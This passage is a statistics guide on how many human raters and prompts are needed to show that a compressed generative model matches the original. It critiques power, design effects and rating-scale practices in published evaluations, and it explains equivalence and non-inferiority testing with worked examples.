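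Power calculations made after a study can still be legitimate. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to treating planned power as always desirable and later calculations as always suspect. The objection is fair when the calculation uses a difference chosen independently of the data. For example, a reader can calculate the chance that a published five-person panel had of detecting a loss of 0.3 points. The result describes the panel's design, whether the reader calculates it before or after the ratings come in. Christensen does this for a hypothetical trial that needed 94 patients per group and recruited 60, which reduced its power from 80% to 61%. But he allows the calculation only to explain why a trial was inconclusive, never to support a negative result.

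### How much power do human evaluations have?

The standard reference for research on language models is *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020). It covers 117 rating-scale comparisons between a new model and its best competitor, taken from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large language-processing conference. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer, and 57% of the experiments collected three ratings per item.

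To estimate the power of such designs, Card and colleagues measured how much scores in several large rating datasets varied between raters, between items and in how individual raters responded to particular models. They then simulated many experiments with the same variation and counted how often the test detected the difference they had built in. With the variation typical of most of these datasets, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which most developers would not call negligible. Even in a dataset with little variation, detecting a difference of 0.05, or 0.2 points on the five-point scale, took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

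Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Because a small panel can find a difference only when chance has enlarged it, Card and colleagues warn that such findings tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes reverse its direction. A five-person panel that reports a significant loss may therefore make the compressed model look worse than it is.

Panels have not grown much since then. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts. Among those that gave the number of raters, the median was three, and 20% used two. The median number of rated samples was 170. Only 9% of the papers reported any statistical measures, and none used a power analysis to decide how many samples to collect. The two surveys cover different kinds of papers, so comparing them gives only a rough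 trend, but three raters was the most common choice in both.

Forced choices need large numbers too. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of judgments that provides 90% power at the 5% level:

n ≈ 2.63 / m²

Here m is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. If people prefer the original 56% of the time, m is 0.06 and the study needs about 731 judgments. Five raters who each compare 30 pairs supply 150, which is enough only if the true win rate is about 63% or higher. The formula treats the judgments as independent. It also leaves out ties, so a study in which most raters choose "same" has far fewer usable judgments than it collected.

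Close win rates are common enough for this to matter. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 judgments each on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. In 18% of the pairs, the win rate was within ten points of 50%, and detecting a difference typically took about 500 judgments. Most pairs on the site are unrelated models. An original and its compressed version share most of their behaviour, so their win rate should be even closer to 50%. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often reflect low power rather than equivalence between the models.

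### Enough examples to find a difference, or to show a match?

A developer can solve this problem by doing a power analysis first and collecting the required number of ratings, but only if the analysis is designed for the claim the developer wants to make.

Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) planned *Judge the Judges* more carefully than most studies. They had twelve language models write product reviews and asked people to tell these from real Amazon reviews. Their power analysis suggested that they needed human judgments on at least 111 examples per model to conclude that the machine-written reviews were "comparable in quality" to real ones. They used 150 per model, added 1,800 real reviews, recruited 900 people and collected five judgments on every review.

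They give a significance level of 0.05 for this calculation, but not how large a difference would still count as "comparable". Without that figure, no number of examples can be enough to show comparability. The article by Christensen that they cite includes the usual formula for detecting a difference. Under that formula, if about half the reviews in each of two groups of 111 pass as real, a test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 19 percentage points. A null result from such a test would not rule out gaps too large for most readers to call the groups comparable.

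Power to detect a difference is the chance of a significant result when the models differ by a stated amount. Power to show equivalence is the chance of ruling out every difference that matters when the models are equal or nearly so. Christensen estimates that showing equivalence often takes at least four times as many observations. He writes that the most common fault in published equivalence studies is to plan and analyse them as searches for a difference, then treat the lack of a significant one as proof of equivalence. Lesaffre (2008), in *Superiority, equivalence, and non-inferiority trials*, adds that no statistical method can prove two treatments exactly equal. A study can show at most that they are not too different.

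Gârbacea and colleagues found a difference, so they did not have to rely on a null result. People labelled 79% of the real reviews as real, but only 46% of the machine-written ones as real, a gap of 33 points.

### The case for a small panel

Developers can reasonably defend using small panels because they rarely rely on five raters alone. Compression often changes a model only slightly, and the developer has usually run automatic tests on thousands of examples. The panel is there to catch a serious fault that those tests missed, such as a voice that has become robotic.

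Small panels are well suited to detecting large losses. In the listening test by Kawamura and colleagues, quantizing only the vocoder to 4 bits lowered ratings by 1.18 points. If the paired differences have an SD of 0.5, five raters would detect a loss of that size 97% of the time. A null result would then be strong evidence against such a loss, raising the probability that there is none from 50% to about 97%. The best quantized version in that test lost 0.41 points, and the same five raters would detect a loss of that size only 29% of the time.

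The rest of the defence relies on evidence from outside the panel. Suppose that experience with similar models and good automatic scores have already made the developer 80% confident that there is no loss, with a loss of 0.3 points as the alternative. A non-significant result from five raters raises this to 82%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so the developer should present that evidence as the main support and let readers judge it.

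That evidence may be weaker than it looks. The same 4-bit rounding barely affected one of Park and colleagues' speech systems and badly damaged another, so experience with one model does not reliably predict how the next will respond. Automatic scores can also fail to reflect what people notice, as happened with Marchisio and colleagues' quantized model. A developer who relies on these scores needs some reason to think they are sensitive to the kind of damage at issue, and results from a panel too small to detect that damage cannot provide that reason.

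A small panel can still support a definite statement about large losses if the developer reports the interval for the difference. If five raters give the compressed model 0.1 points less on average, with an SD of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from −0.72 to 0.52. The developer can then say that automatic scores barely changed and that the ratings are hard to reconcile with a loss of more than about 0.7 points. Saying only that "raters found no difference" omits that limit, and the ratings fall well short of showing that the compressed model matches the original.

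Lee also suggests using small studies as pilots to indicate whether a conclusive study is affordable. A pilot of 30 to 100 judgments gives a win rate, which the formula uses to estimate how many judgments the full study needs. That estimate is very rough. A win rate of 56% from 50 judgments has a 95% interval of about 42% to 70%. The full study would need only 66 judgments if the true win rate were 70%, but more than 26,000 if it were 51%.

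## What a small panel can and cannot represent

Lee's formula uses the number of judgments, whereas the power calculations for the running example used the number of raters. Five people who each compare 200 pairs of outputs supply 1,000 judgments, but if one of them is unusually sensitive to the compressed model's faults, that sensitivity affects 200 judgments. The outputs are also a sample, because the developer chooses only a few of the many prompts users might enter. Whether the result holds for other people and prompts depends on how many of each the study included.

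### Raters and prompts as samples

If every rater scores both models on every prompt, each rater gives one paired difference per prompt. A rater's general generosity cancels out of these differences, as in the running example. The differences still vary because some raters mind the effects of compression more than others do, and because those effects are more noticeable on some prompts. The remaining variation, called the residual, includes a rater's reaction to a particular output and moments of inattention.

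Statisticians call the variance from each source a variance component. With r raters and i items (here, prompts),

Variance of the mean difference = rater variance / r + item variance / i + residual variance / (r × i)

and the standard error (SE) is the square root of this sum.

This example uses variance components of 0.04 for raters, 0.16 for items and 0.64 for the residual, which correspond to standard deviations (SDs) of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The last column of the table gives the SE a developer would get by treating every paired difference as independent.

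| Raters | Items | Paired differences | SE | SE if all were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.150 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 0.054 | 0.014 |

With five raters, the rater part of the variance is 0.04 / 5 = 0.008 no matter how many prompts they score, so the SE cannot fall below √0.008 ≈ 0.089. Going from 20 prompts to 200 achieves most of the possible reduction in SE, and a further 10,000 prompts would reduce it very little.

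A developer who treats the 1,000 differences as independent gets a standard error less than a third of the correct one. The resulting interval is far too narrow, so the developer may report a difference that reflects the tastes of five people, or rule out a loss that the wider public would notice.

The paired t test in the running example avoids part of this problem because it uses one average per rater. But if all the raters scored the same prompts, any peculiarity of those prompts affects all their averages and does not show up in the spread between raters. With five raters and 20 prompts, the test would give an SE of about 0.12 instead of 0.150, and its result would apply to new raters judging the same prompts. To cover new prompts as well, the developer can fit a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the variation between raters and between prompts separately. With five raters,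 however, the estimate of the variation between raters is very rough.

### Dividing a rating budget

Each rater can score a separate set of prompts, in which case the item variance is divided by the total number of judgments instead of the number of shared prompts. The table compares ways of allocating 1,000 paired judgments, using the same variance components as before.

| Raters | Prompts per rater | Prompts in total | SE |
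|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200, shared | 200 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 200, separate | 1,000 | 0.094 |
| 20 | 50, shared | 50 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 50, separate | 1,000 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 10, separate | 1,000 | 0.035 |

Twenty raters with separate prompts achieve about the same precision as the twenty in the previous table, who needed four times as many judgments. Generating the extra outputs usually costs little compared with paying raters for their time. Separate prompts also simplify the analysis. Because the rater averages don't share prompts, an ordinary paired t test on them accounts for the sampling of both raters and prompts. However, nobody can check whether raters agree about the same output unless they score some prompts in common, so it helps to include a few that everyone scores.

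Recruiting and instructing raters costs money too. If adding one rater costs as much as c judgments, the most efficient number of separate prompts per rater is

√[ c × (item variance + residual variance) / rater variance ]

With these components and c = 20, the best allocation is 20 prompts per rater. A budget equal to 1,000 judgments would then cover 25 raters and give an SE of 0.057. The same budget would give an SE of 0.094 with five raters judging 180 prompts each.

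Crowdsourcing can reach more people, but the developer may not know how many raters the panel effectively contains. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (2023) describes listening tests in which nine different people rated each recording. The researchers note that on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, they could not control the number of participants or how many recordings each one rated. If one worker supplies half of all judgments and nine others share the rest equally, the ten count as only about 3.6 raters in the first term of the formula. To get that figure, square the total number of judgments, then divide by the sum of the squares of each rater's count.

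### How many listeners speech researchers need

In *Are we using enough listeners?*, Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015) found that more than 60% of the speech-synthesis papers at a major conference in 2014 drew conclusions from tests with no more than about 20 listeners. To test the effect of panel size, they drew smaller samples of listeners from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a competition in which listeners rated ten speech-synthesis systems and natural speech. They found that the number of significant differences between systems became stable only with more than 30 listeners. They recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 judgments per mean opinion score (MOS), and more in uncontrolled online tests.

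Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, ran a similar analysis on a test in which listeners scored several versions of a sentence side by side, from 0 to 100. In Hindi, it took at least 20 listeners for the system ranking to correlate above 0.9 with the ranking from the full test. With fewer than 40 listeners and fewer than 40 sentences, adding listeners helped more than adding sentences.

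In the largest of these studies, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven speech systems from 1,915 listeners in ten Indian languages. Rankings became stable with 100 to 200 listeners, by a stricter standard of 0.95. But a stable ranking is much easier to get than a precise comparison of two similar systems. With that many listeners, the confidence intervals (CIs) for the systems' scores were on average 17 to 21 points wide, whereas the second and third systems in the full results were only about 5 points apart. Under the usual Elo formula, which converts a gap in scores into a win rate, a 5-point gap means that the higher-scoring system wins about 51% of the time. An original model and a good compressed version could easily be that close.

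Even the reported intervals may be too narrow. Anand and colleagues calculated them by resampling the preference data, but they do not mention resampling whole listeners. If they resampled individual comparisons instead, they treated each one as independent.

A more direct check is to repeat the study with new people. *Comprehensive evaluation of statistical speech waveform synthesis* (2018) reports the results of running the same listening test twice with different listeners, 100 in total. If a small panel's result depends heavily on who took part, a second panel has a good chance of revealing it.

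### Eleven people and 220 choices

*Foveated Diffusion* (Chao, Yariv and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to generate images and video with less computation. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so the method generates that region at high resolution and the rest at low resolution. The researchers adapted an existing image model to work this way instead of compressing it, but they claim, as many do about compressed models, that the output looks as good as the original.

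Eleven people aged 21 to 32 took part in the test of the new method. On each trial, a participant looked at a red dot marking the centre of the high-resolution region, saw two images for one second each, and chose the one with the higher overall quality. Each participant made 20 choices between the new method and full-resolution output, and 40 more that involved a cruder mixed-resolution method. The images came from 40 prompts, and each method appeared first equally often.

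Chao and colleagues pooled the 220 choices for each pair of methods and applied a two-sided binomial test, which calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if every choice were a fair coin toss. Participants chose the new method over full resolution 47.3% of the time (p = 0.48). Chao and colleagues write that a p-value above 0.05 means the two methods are "perceptually indistinguishable", and conclude that the study confirms this for viewers whose gaze stays on the high-resolution region.

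The reported numbers are slightly inconsistent, though not enough to affect the conclusion. A share of 47.3% is 104 votes out of 220, for which the exact test gives p = 0.46, and the percentages for the other two pairs do not match any whole number of votes out of 220. More importantly, the test can only provide evidence against indistinguishability. By Lee's formula, 220 independent choices give 90% power only if the true win rate is at least 11 percentage points from 50%.

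An interval is more informative. If the choices are independent, the SE is √(0.473 × 0.527 / 220) = 0.034. The 90% interval, the level that equivalence tests normally use, runs from about 42% to 53%. But each person made 20 of the choices, and people may differ in how much they notice or dislike a blurred periphery. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance:

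Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. Because the paper gives only pooled votes, a reader has to assume a value for ρ.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent choices | 90% CI for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 220 | 41.7% to 52.8% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 113 | 39.5% to 55.0% |
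| 0.10 | 2.90 | 76 | 37.8% to 56.7% |

A correlation of 0.05 nearly halves the effective sample. It would arise if people's long-run preference rates had an SD of about 11 percentage points, for example with one person choosing the compressed model 36% of the time and another 58%. If a developer had decided in advance to count a win rate as low as 40% as a match, the study would support a match with independent choices but narrowly fail to support one with ρ at 0.05. The 40 prompts could add more correlation, because each one appeared in five or six choices on average.

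If raters cannot tell the images apart, they choose at random and their choices are independent, so the binomial test is a valid way to reject indistinguishability. But a study that aims to establish a match has to rule out the possibility that raters do see a difference, and in that case there is no reason to expect them all to react in the same way.

Unlike many small panels, this one also judged a cruder method. Full-resolution images beat it 90.8% of the time, and the new method beat it 87.4% of the time. These results show that participants could see serious faults under the test conditions, so the near-even split was not simply the result of one-second viewing times. This is good evidence against a large loss. If Chao and colleagues had also published the eleven individual win rates, readers could have estimated the correlation.

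The design effect grows with the number of ratings each person gives. If each of the fifteen listeners in the test by Kawamura and colleagues rated all 30 utterances and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 2.45 and the MOS intervals widen from about ±0.09 to about ±0.14. The original model's interval would still lie above those of all the quantized versions. In the Hindi test by Varadhan and colleagues, 113 listeners each rated 100 sentences, and the interval of ±0.42 for one system is what 11,300 independent ratings would give. If ρ is 0.05, that interval widens to about ±1.0.

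### Two arguments for small panels

Ku, Li and colleagues (2023) collected extra data to justify using three raters per model in *ImagenHub*, a common benchmark for about 30 image-generation models. They had ten people rate 15 images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. As they added raters, the average score stayed near 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the SD rose. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa measures agreement between raters and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, fell from about 0.70 with three raters to 0.64 with ten. Since the average hardly moved and agreement declined slightly, they settled on three raters for efficiency.

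The steady average is weak evidence because it comes from one group of raters, added one after another. A different first three raters might have given a different average. It also covers only one model, whereas a comparison of two models depends on how much the perceived difference between the models varies from rater to rater.

The decline in alpha does not favour three raters either. Alpha describes how well individual raters agree, but the benchmark reports their average, which becomes more reliable as raters are added. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability a of one:

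Reliability of the average = k × a / [1 + (k − 1) × a]

If alpha is used for a, the average of three raters with an alpha of 0.70 has a reliability of 0.88, and the average of ten raters with an alpha of 0.64 has a reliability of 0.95.

Three raters were enough for many of the benchmark's comparisons because the gaps were large. For example, overall scores for methods that edit images from text instructions ranged from 0.01 to 0.47. Three raters were too few for close comparisons. Ku and colleagues report "no significant difference" between the models ControlNet and UniControl, which both scored 0.23 overall, with spreads of 0.04 and 0.07. If those spreads are SDs across the three raters, an unpaired 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.13, which is more than half of either model's score.

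Thomas, Lim and colleagues (2025) used a different argument in *Generative Action Tell-Tales*, a study of human movement in generated videos. For each of their two rating scales, they took the five videos with the most raters and calculated the SD of the scores as they added raters one at a time. The SD levelled off after about nine or ten raters, so they inferred that the ratings were "statistically stable and reliable" and that they had enough raters.

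The number of raters at which the SD levels off does not indicate whether the mean score is precise enough for a particular comparison. The SD levels off because it is approaching the true spread of opinion, which may be wide or narrow. If it settles at 2 points on a ten-point scale, then with ten raters the SE of a video's mean score is 2 / √10 = 0.63 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.4 points either way. If it settled at 0.2 instead, it would level off at about the same number of raters, but the interval would be a tenth as wide.

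Such a curve would flatten anyway, because each new rater is a smaller share of the total. With ten raters and roughly normal scores, the 95% interval for the true SD still runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value. Thomas and colleagues mainly needed scores to correlate with an automatic metric across 300 videos, and each average can be less precise for that purpose than for claiming that two models match. A developer making that claim should plot the SE of the paired difference, or the width of its interval, and decide beforehand how small it has to be.

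### Agreement between raters

Developers often report agreement statistics as evidence that a panel is reliable, but these statistics depend heavily on how much the outputs differ in quality. Raters agree easily when some outputs are excellent and others are broken. When all the outputs are about equally good or bad, small disagreements make up a large share of the variation in scores, so alpha falls. In the benchmark by Ku and colleagues, an image-editing method called SDEdit averaged 0.04 out of 1, so raters nearly always judged it a failure, yet alpha was only 0.13.

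Raters can also agree closely on quality and still disagree about the compressed model. Five raters may all rank a sharp portrait above a garbled one but disagree about whether compression made the portrait worse. When comparing two models, the agreement that matters is agreement on the paired differences, which the rater and residual components describe.

Removing raters who disagree makes the statistics look better but doesn't necessarily make the panel more representative. Thomas and colleagues started with 246 participants. They excluded people who rated repeated videos inconsistently, a sensible check for carelessness, and people whose scores were statistical outliers. They then excluded anyone whose ratings correlated below 0.55 with the average of the others. That left 121 people on one scale and 141 on the other, with average correlations of about 0.71. Part of that agreement is a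 result of the selection. If some of the excluded people were attentive viewers with unusual tastes, the remaining panel represents a narrower public than the one that will watch the videos.

### When these raters are the ones who matter

The rater term belongs in the formula only if the developer wants to generalise to other people. A film studio, for example, may need to know only whether its own five sound engineers would accept a compressed voice model, and it can ask all five. Statisticians call these raters fixed, in contrast to random raters, who represent a larger population. With five fixed raters and 200 prompts, removing the rater term reduces the SE from 0.097 to √(0.0008 + 0.00064) = 0.038.

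The developer can then claim that "our five engineers rated the two models almost equally on prompts like these", but needs the larger SE to claim that "listeners cannot tell the difference". Using expert raters does not remove the problem. In the Blizzard data, Wester and colleagues found that speech experts identified many differences between systems, but that their rankings of how closely voices resembled the target speaker matched the overall ranking less well than other groups' rankings did. They warn that experts' preferences may differ from the public's.

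The same distinction applies to prompts. A train operator whose system speaks the same 40 announcements every day can test all 40 and treat them as fixed, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant cannot.

Even a large random sample has to come from the right population. Cooper and colleagues advise including language learners in the evaluation of a speech system meant for them. Adding more native speakers would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure what learners think.

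### What the rating scale can register

A scale may also be too coarse to show a difference that raters notice. MOS categories are ordinal, so they are ordered but the steps between them need not be equal, and averaging treats them as equal. Suppose compression moves 10% of the outputs from "good" to "fair" and another 10% from "good" to "excellent". The average stays the same, although users may mind the first change more than they welcome the second.

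Cooper and colleagues recommend rank-based tests for such data, including the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired scores. This test still compares the sizes of the differences, so it depends on some assumptions about the scale. With one difference per rater, a panel of five can never reach significance at the 5% level. Even if all five prefer the original, p is 0.06, the same as in a test that counts only the direction of each difference. Running the test on hundreds of individual ratings produces smaller p-values, but only by treating those ratings as independent.

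Coarse rating scales hide small losses in quality. Ku and colleagues used a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 because raters agreed more than on a longer scale and gave less extreme scores than on a yes-or-no one. An image with some artifacts but recognisable objects gets 0.5 for visual quality, and it still gets 0.5 if compression adds a few more artifacts.

Scores near the top of the scale cause a similar problem, as with the near-perfect scores for avoiding demographic bias in the Kenyan study. The ceiling also reduces the spread of the scores, which shortens the error bars and makes the result look precise. Cooper and colleagues cite abundant evidence that basic MOS tests of naturalness have become saturated in this way. They add that direct comparisons can reveal finer differences and that harder sentences can separate systems that sound alike on easy ones.

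Scores also depend on what else is in the test. Listeners tend to spread their ratings across the whole scale, whatever range of quality they hear, which is called range-equalizing bias. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) describes an experiment on this bias in which researchers repeatedly discarded the lower-rated half of the systems and had new listeners rate the rest. The bias implies that one terrible system can push the scores of two good ones closer together. The small 32-bit model that scored 1.20 in the test by Kawamura and colleagues may have had this effect on the other versions.

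Labelling one output as the reference can widen the gap between scores. In the study by Varadhan and colleagues, listeners rating Tamil speech scored the best synthetic voice 13.8 points below a human recording when the test labelled the recording as the reference. When a separate group heard the recording without the label, the gap was 2.1 points. A developer who labels the original model's output as the reference may therefore measure how closely the compressed model imitates it rather than which output people prefer.

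### Outputs too alike to separate

Compressed models often produce outputs very close to the original's, and raters may then choose almost at random. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta studied this in *Compare without Despair* (2024) with pairs of older language models such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B. They generated five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles and asked people which summary in each pair they preferred. Raters picked the same model across an article's five pairs only 46% of the time.

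To predict when this will happen, Ghosh and colleagues generate several outputs from each model for the same prompt and measure how similar the outputs are within each model and between the two. Their score, separability, is the higher of the two within-model similarities minus the between-model similarity. When separability was below about 0.2, most sets of human choices were inconsistent. Separability is low when the two models write nearly the same thing or when each varies so much that neither has a recognisable style.

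Each output is also a sample, so a verdict on one prompt may depend on which pair of outputs the developer happened to generate. If several raters score the same prompt, the developer can generate a new pair for each rater so that one unusually good or bad output does not affect every rating.

Forcing raters to choose can also dilute a real preference. Suppose 80% of the pairs look identical to raters, who choose at random, and the original wins 75% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75% = 55%. By Lee's formula, a study would need about 1,050 independent choices for 90% power to detect this preference.

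Testing only prompts with high separability would give more consistent choices, but it would also exaggerate how often ordinary users see a difference. Ghosh and colleagues warn that such filtering can bias the results, and suggest sampling from several ranges of separability instead. A developer can estimate the average loss with prompts drawn at random from real use, and look for faults with a second set chosen for its difficulty. Pooling the two sets would give an average that doesn't reflect the mix of prompts users enter.

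## Tests that can show equivalence

More raters and prompts narrow the interval for the difference between two models, but the developer still needs a rule for when it is narrow enough to claim a match. An ordinary significance test cannot provide that rule, because it assumes the two averages are equal, and a small panel may not supply enough evidence to reject that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes that the averages differ by at least a margin m, and the developer must collect enough evidence to reject this assumption. A small or noisy panel therefore makes it harder to claim a match.

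Before seeing the ratings, the developer sets m to the largest difference that would not matter. How to justify that choice is a separate question. The examples here use 0.25 and 0.5 points on a five-point scale.

### Two one-sided tests

*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) described what is now the standard method for showing equivalence. Schuirmann worked at the US Food and Drug Administration on how a manufacturer can show that a substitute for an existing drug delivers the same amount of it to the blood, a problem much like showing that a compressed model matches the original.

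The compressed model could differ from the original by m or more in two ways, by being that much worse or that much better. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) tests each possibility separately:

1. Calculate the mean paired difference d̄ (compressed minus original) and its standard error (SE).
2. Test the hypothesis that the compressed model is worse by m or more, using t = (d̄ + m) / SE.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is better by m or more, using t = (m − d̄) / SE.
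4. Declare equivalence only if both values of t exceed the one-sided 5% threshold, which is 2.13 for five raters.

In the running example, d̄ is −0.3 and the SE is 0.032. With m = 0.5, the two values of t are 6.3 and 25, so the developer can reject both hypotheses and conclude the models are equivalent to within half a point. The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values, here 0.002. With m = 0.25, the test in step 2 gives t = −1.6, so the developer cannot claim equivalence.

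### Why the 90% interval decides

Both tests succeed when

d̄ − t × SE > −m and d̄ + t × SE < m

where t is now the threshold. In other words, the interval d̄ ± t × SE must lie entirely between −m and +m. Because this t cuts off 5% in each tail, the interval is the 90% confidence interval (CI). For the running example it runs from −0.37 to −0.23, which is inside ±0.5 but not inside ±0.25.

The chance of a false claim stays at or below 5% even though TOST runs two tests at that level, because the true difference cannot be beyond both margins at once. If the compressed model is worse by m or more, a false claim requires the test in step 2 to go wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives the formal result that the maximum error rate is exactly 5%, with no correction for running two tests. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*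 (2026) explains, a 95% interval corresponds to an ordinary test against zero at the 5% level, and a 90% interval corresponds to TOST at the same level. A developer who requires the 95% interval to fit inside the margin is running a stricter TOST, at the 2.5% level.

Schuirmann compared TOST with the method then in common use, a form of the power argument that Hoenig and Heisey later criticised. In one of his examples, m is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The older method declares equivalence when the SE is 6 but not when it is 2, because the smaller SE makes the same difference significant. Greater precision can therefore prevent a finding of equivalence. TOST gives the sensible answer in both cases. It does not declare equivalence with the larger SE, because the 90% interval runs from about −1 to 21 and so extends just past m. It does with the smaller SE, because the interval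 runs from about 6 to 14.

### Non-inferiority

A developer replacing a model with a cheaper one may not mind if users prefer the cheaper one. A non-inferiority test drops step 3 and keeps only the test against a loss of m or more. The compressed model passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −m, however high the upper end is.

The claim has to match the test. "No worse than the original by more than 0.25 points" needs only a non-inferiority test, while "matches the original" suggests the scores are close in both directions. A higher score can also matter, for example if the compressed model has started giving longer, more flattering answers.

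The two designs also differ in how often they lead to false claims. Suppose the compressed model really is worse by m, but a noisy panel happens to favour it. The interval may then lie above −m but extend beyond +m. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) points out that this result leads to a false claim in a non-inferiority study but not under TOST, because the test against +m fails. In very noisy studies, TOST therefore leads to false claims less than 5% of the time.

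### Four possible outcomes

A developer can run the ordinary test for a difference and the equivalence test on the same ratings. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, explains that the results can show a difference, equivalence, both or neither.

A second panel of five raters gives an example of "neither". Their paired differences are −0.8, −0.3, 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5, with a mean of −0.1 and an SE of 0.22. Two raters prefer the original, two prefer the compressed model and one sees no difference. The table also includes an invented panel of 30 raters with a mean difference of −0.02 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5.

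| Outcome | Panel | Margin | 95% CI | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different, not equivalent | Running example | 0.25 | −0.39 to −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.23 |
| Different and equivalent | Running example | 0.5 | −0.39 to −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.23 |
| Equivalent, no difference found | 30 raters | 0.25 | −0.21 to 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Neither | Second panel | 0.25 | −0.70 to 0.50 | −0.56 to 0.36 |

In the running example, the compressed model can be both different from the original and equivalent to it, because one test is for any difference at all and the other is for a difference smaller than half a point. The raters consistently scored the compressed model lower, so the loss is real, but it is also clearly smaller than half a point.

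The second panel found no significant difference (p = 0.67), but its ratings are compatible with anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of a third of a point. It would also fail the equivalence test at m = 0.5.

Failing an equivalence test does not show that the models differ by more than m. In the running example with m = 0.25, the 90% interval includes losses both smaller and larger than 0.25. The whole interval would have to lie below −0.25 to show that the loss is more than 0.25.

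### Equivalence tests on real systems

Equivalence tests on human ratings of generative systems are rare, but Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues report one in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026). They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer", and compared it with GPT-4o mini, a much larger commercial model. Eleven people listened to both models' adjustments for 30 requests and rated each adjustment from 1 to 5.

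The small model averaged 0.115 points higher, with a standard error of 0.069. The difference was not significant (p = 0.095), so Stylianou and colleagues then ran two one-sided tests (TOST) with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, lies inside the margin, so they conclude that the models are equivalent.

The weak point is the SE, because the regression allows for strict and generous listeners and for easy and hard requests, but not for listeners who differ in how much they prefer one model. The SE of 0.069 is therefore what 330 independent paired differences would give. If listeners' preferences vary with an SD of 0.2 points, as in the earlier example of raters and prompts, the SE rises to about 0.091. With the multiplier for eleven listeners, the 90% interval then runs from −0.05 to 0.28, which extends past the margin of 0.25.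 Stylianou and colleagues could still claim that the small model is non-inferior, because the lower end is far above −0.25, and a manufacturer would probably need only that to use the cheaper model.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of test to benchmark accuracy in *NOLLI*, a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, to find out whether a puzzle's language affects how well a model solves it. They set a margin of 10 percentage points in advance, the same tolerance they had used to sort puzzles by difficulty. On 900 matched pairs of puzzles, all twelve models that could solve more than a few puzzles had equivalent accuracy in the two languages.

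They also ran McNemar's test, which looks for a difference using only the puzzles that a model solved in one language but not the other. It found a difference for four models, the largest being 4.8 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These models' scores in the two languages were therefore statistically different, but still equivalent within the margin used. The published p-values imply a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 8 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a margin of 5 points would not have shown equivalence for that model.

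The evidence for equivalence is stronger here than the evidence for any difference. Choi and colleagues corrected the twelve equivalence tests for multiple comparisons but did not correct McNemar's tests. With the same correction, none of the four differences would be significant.

### How many raters equivalence takes

The required sample size follows from the interval rule. For a reasonably large sample, TOST succeeds when the observed difference is closer to zero than m − z(1 − α) × SE, where z(1 − α) is 1.645 for a 5% test. If the models are truly equal, the observed difference varies around zero, and chance can push it too far in either direction. For 80% power, β, the allowed probability of failure, is 20%, with 10% on each side. The limit therefore has to be z(1 − β/2), or 1.282, standard errors from zero:

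m − z(1 − α) × SE = z(1 − β/2) × SE

Replacing the SE with √(variance / n) and solving for n gives

n = [z(1 − α) + z(1 − β/2)]² × variance / m²

A non-inferiority test can fail in only one direction, so the full 20% chance of a false negative (β) goes on one side, and z(1 − β), or 0.842, replaces z(1 − β/2). For paired differences with an SD of 0.5 and a margin of 0.25, the formulas give 35 raters for equivalence and 25 for non-inferiority. Correcting for the t distribution in small samples raises these to 36 and 27. Singh's published sample-size tables for compressed models use β where an equivalence test at a true difference of zero requires β/2, so their sample sizes give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%.

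A single forced choice has a variance of about 0.25. To show that the preference rate is within 5 percentage points of 50%, a study needs 857 independent choices for equivalence or 619 for non-inferiority. If each person makes 20 choices and those choices have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the equivalence test needs about 1,670 choices from 84 people.

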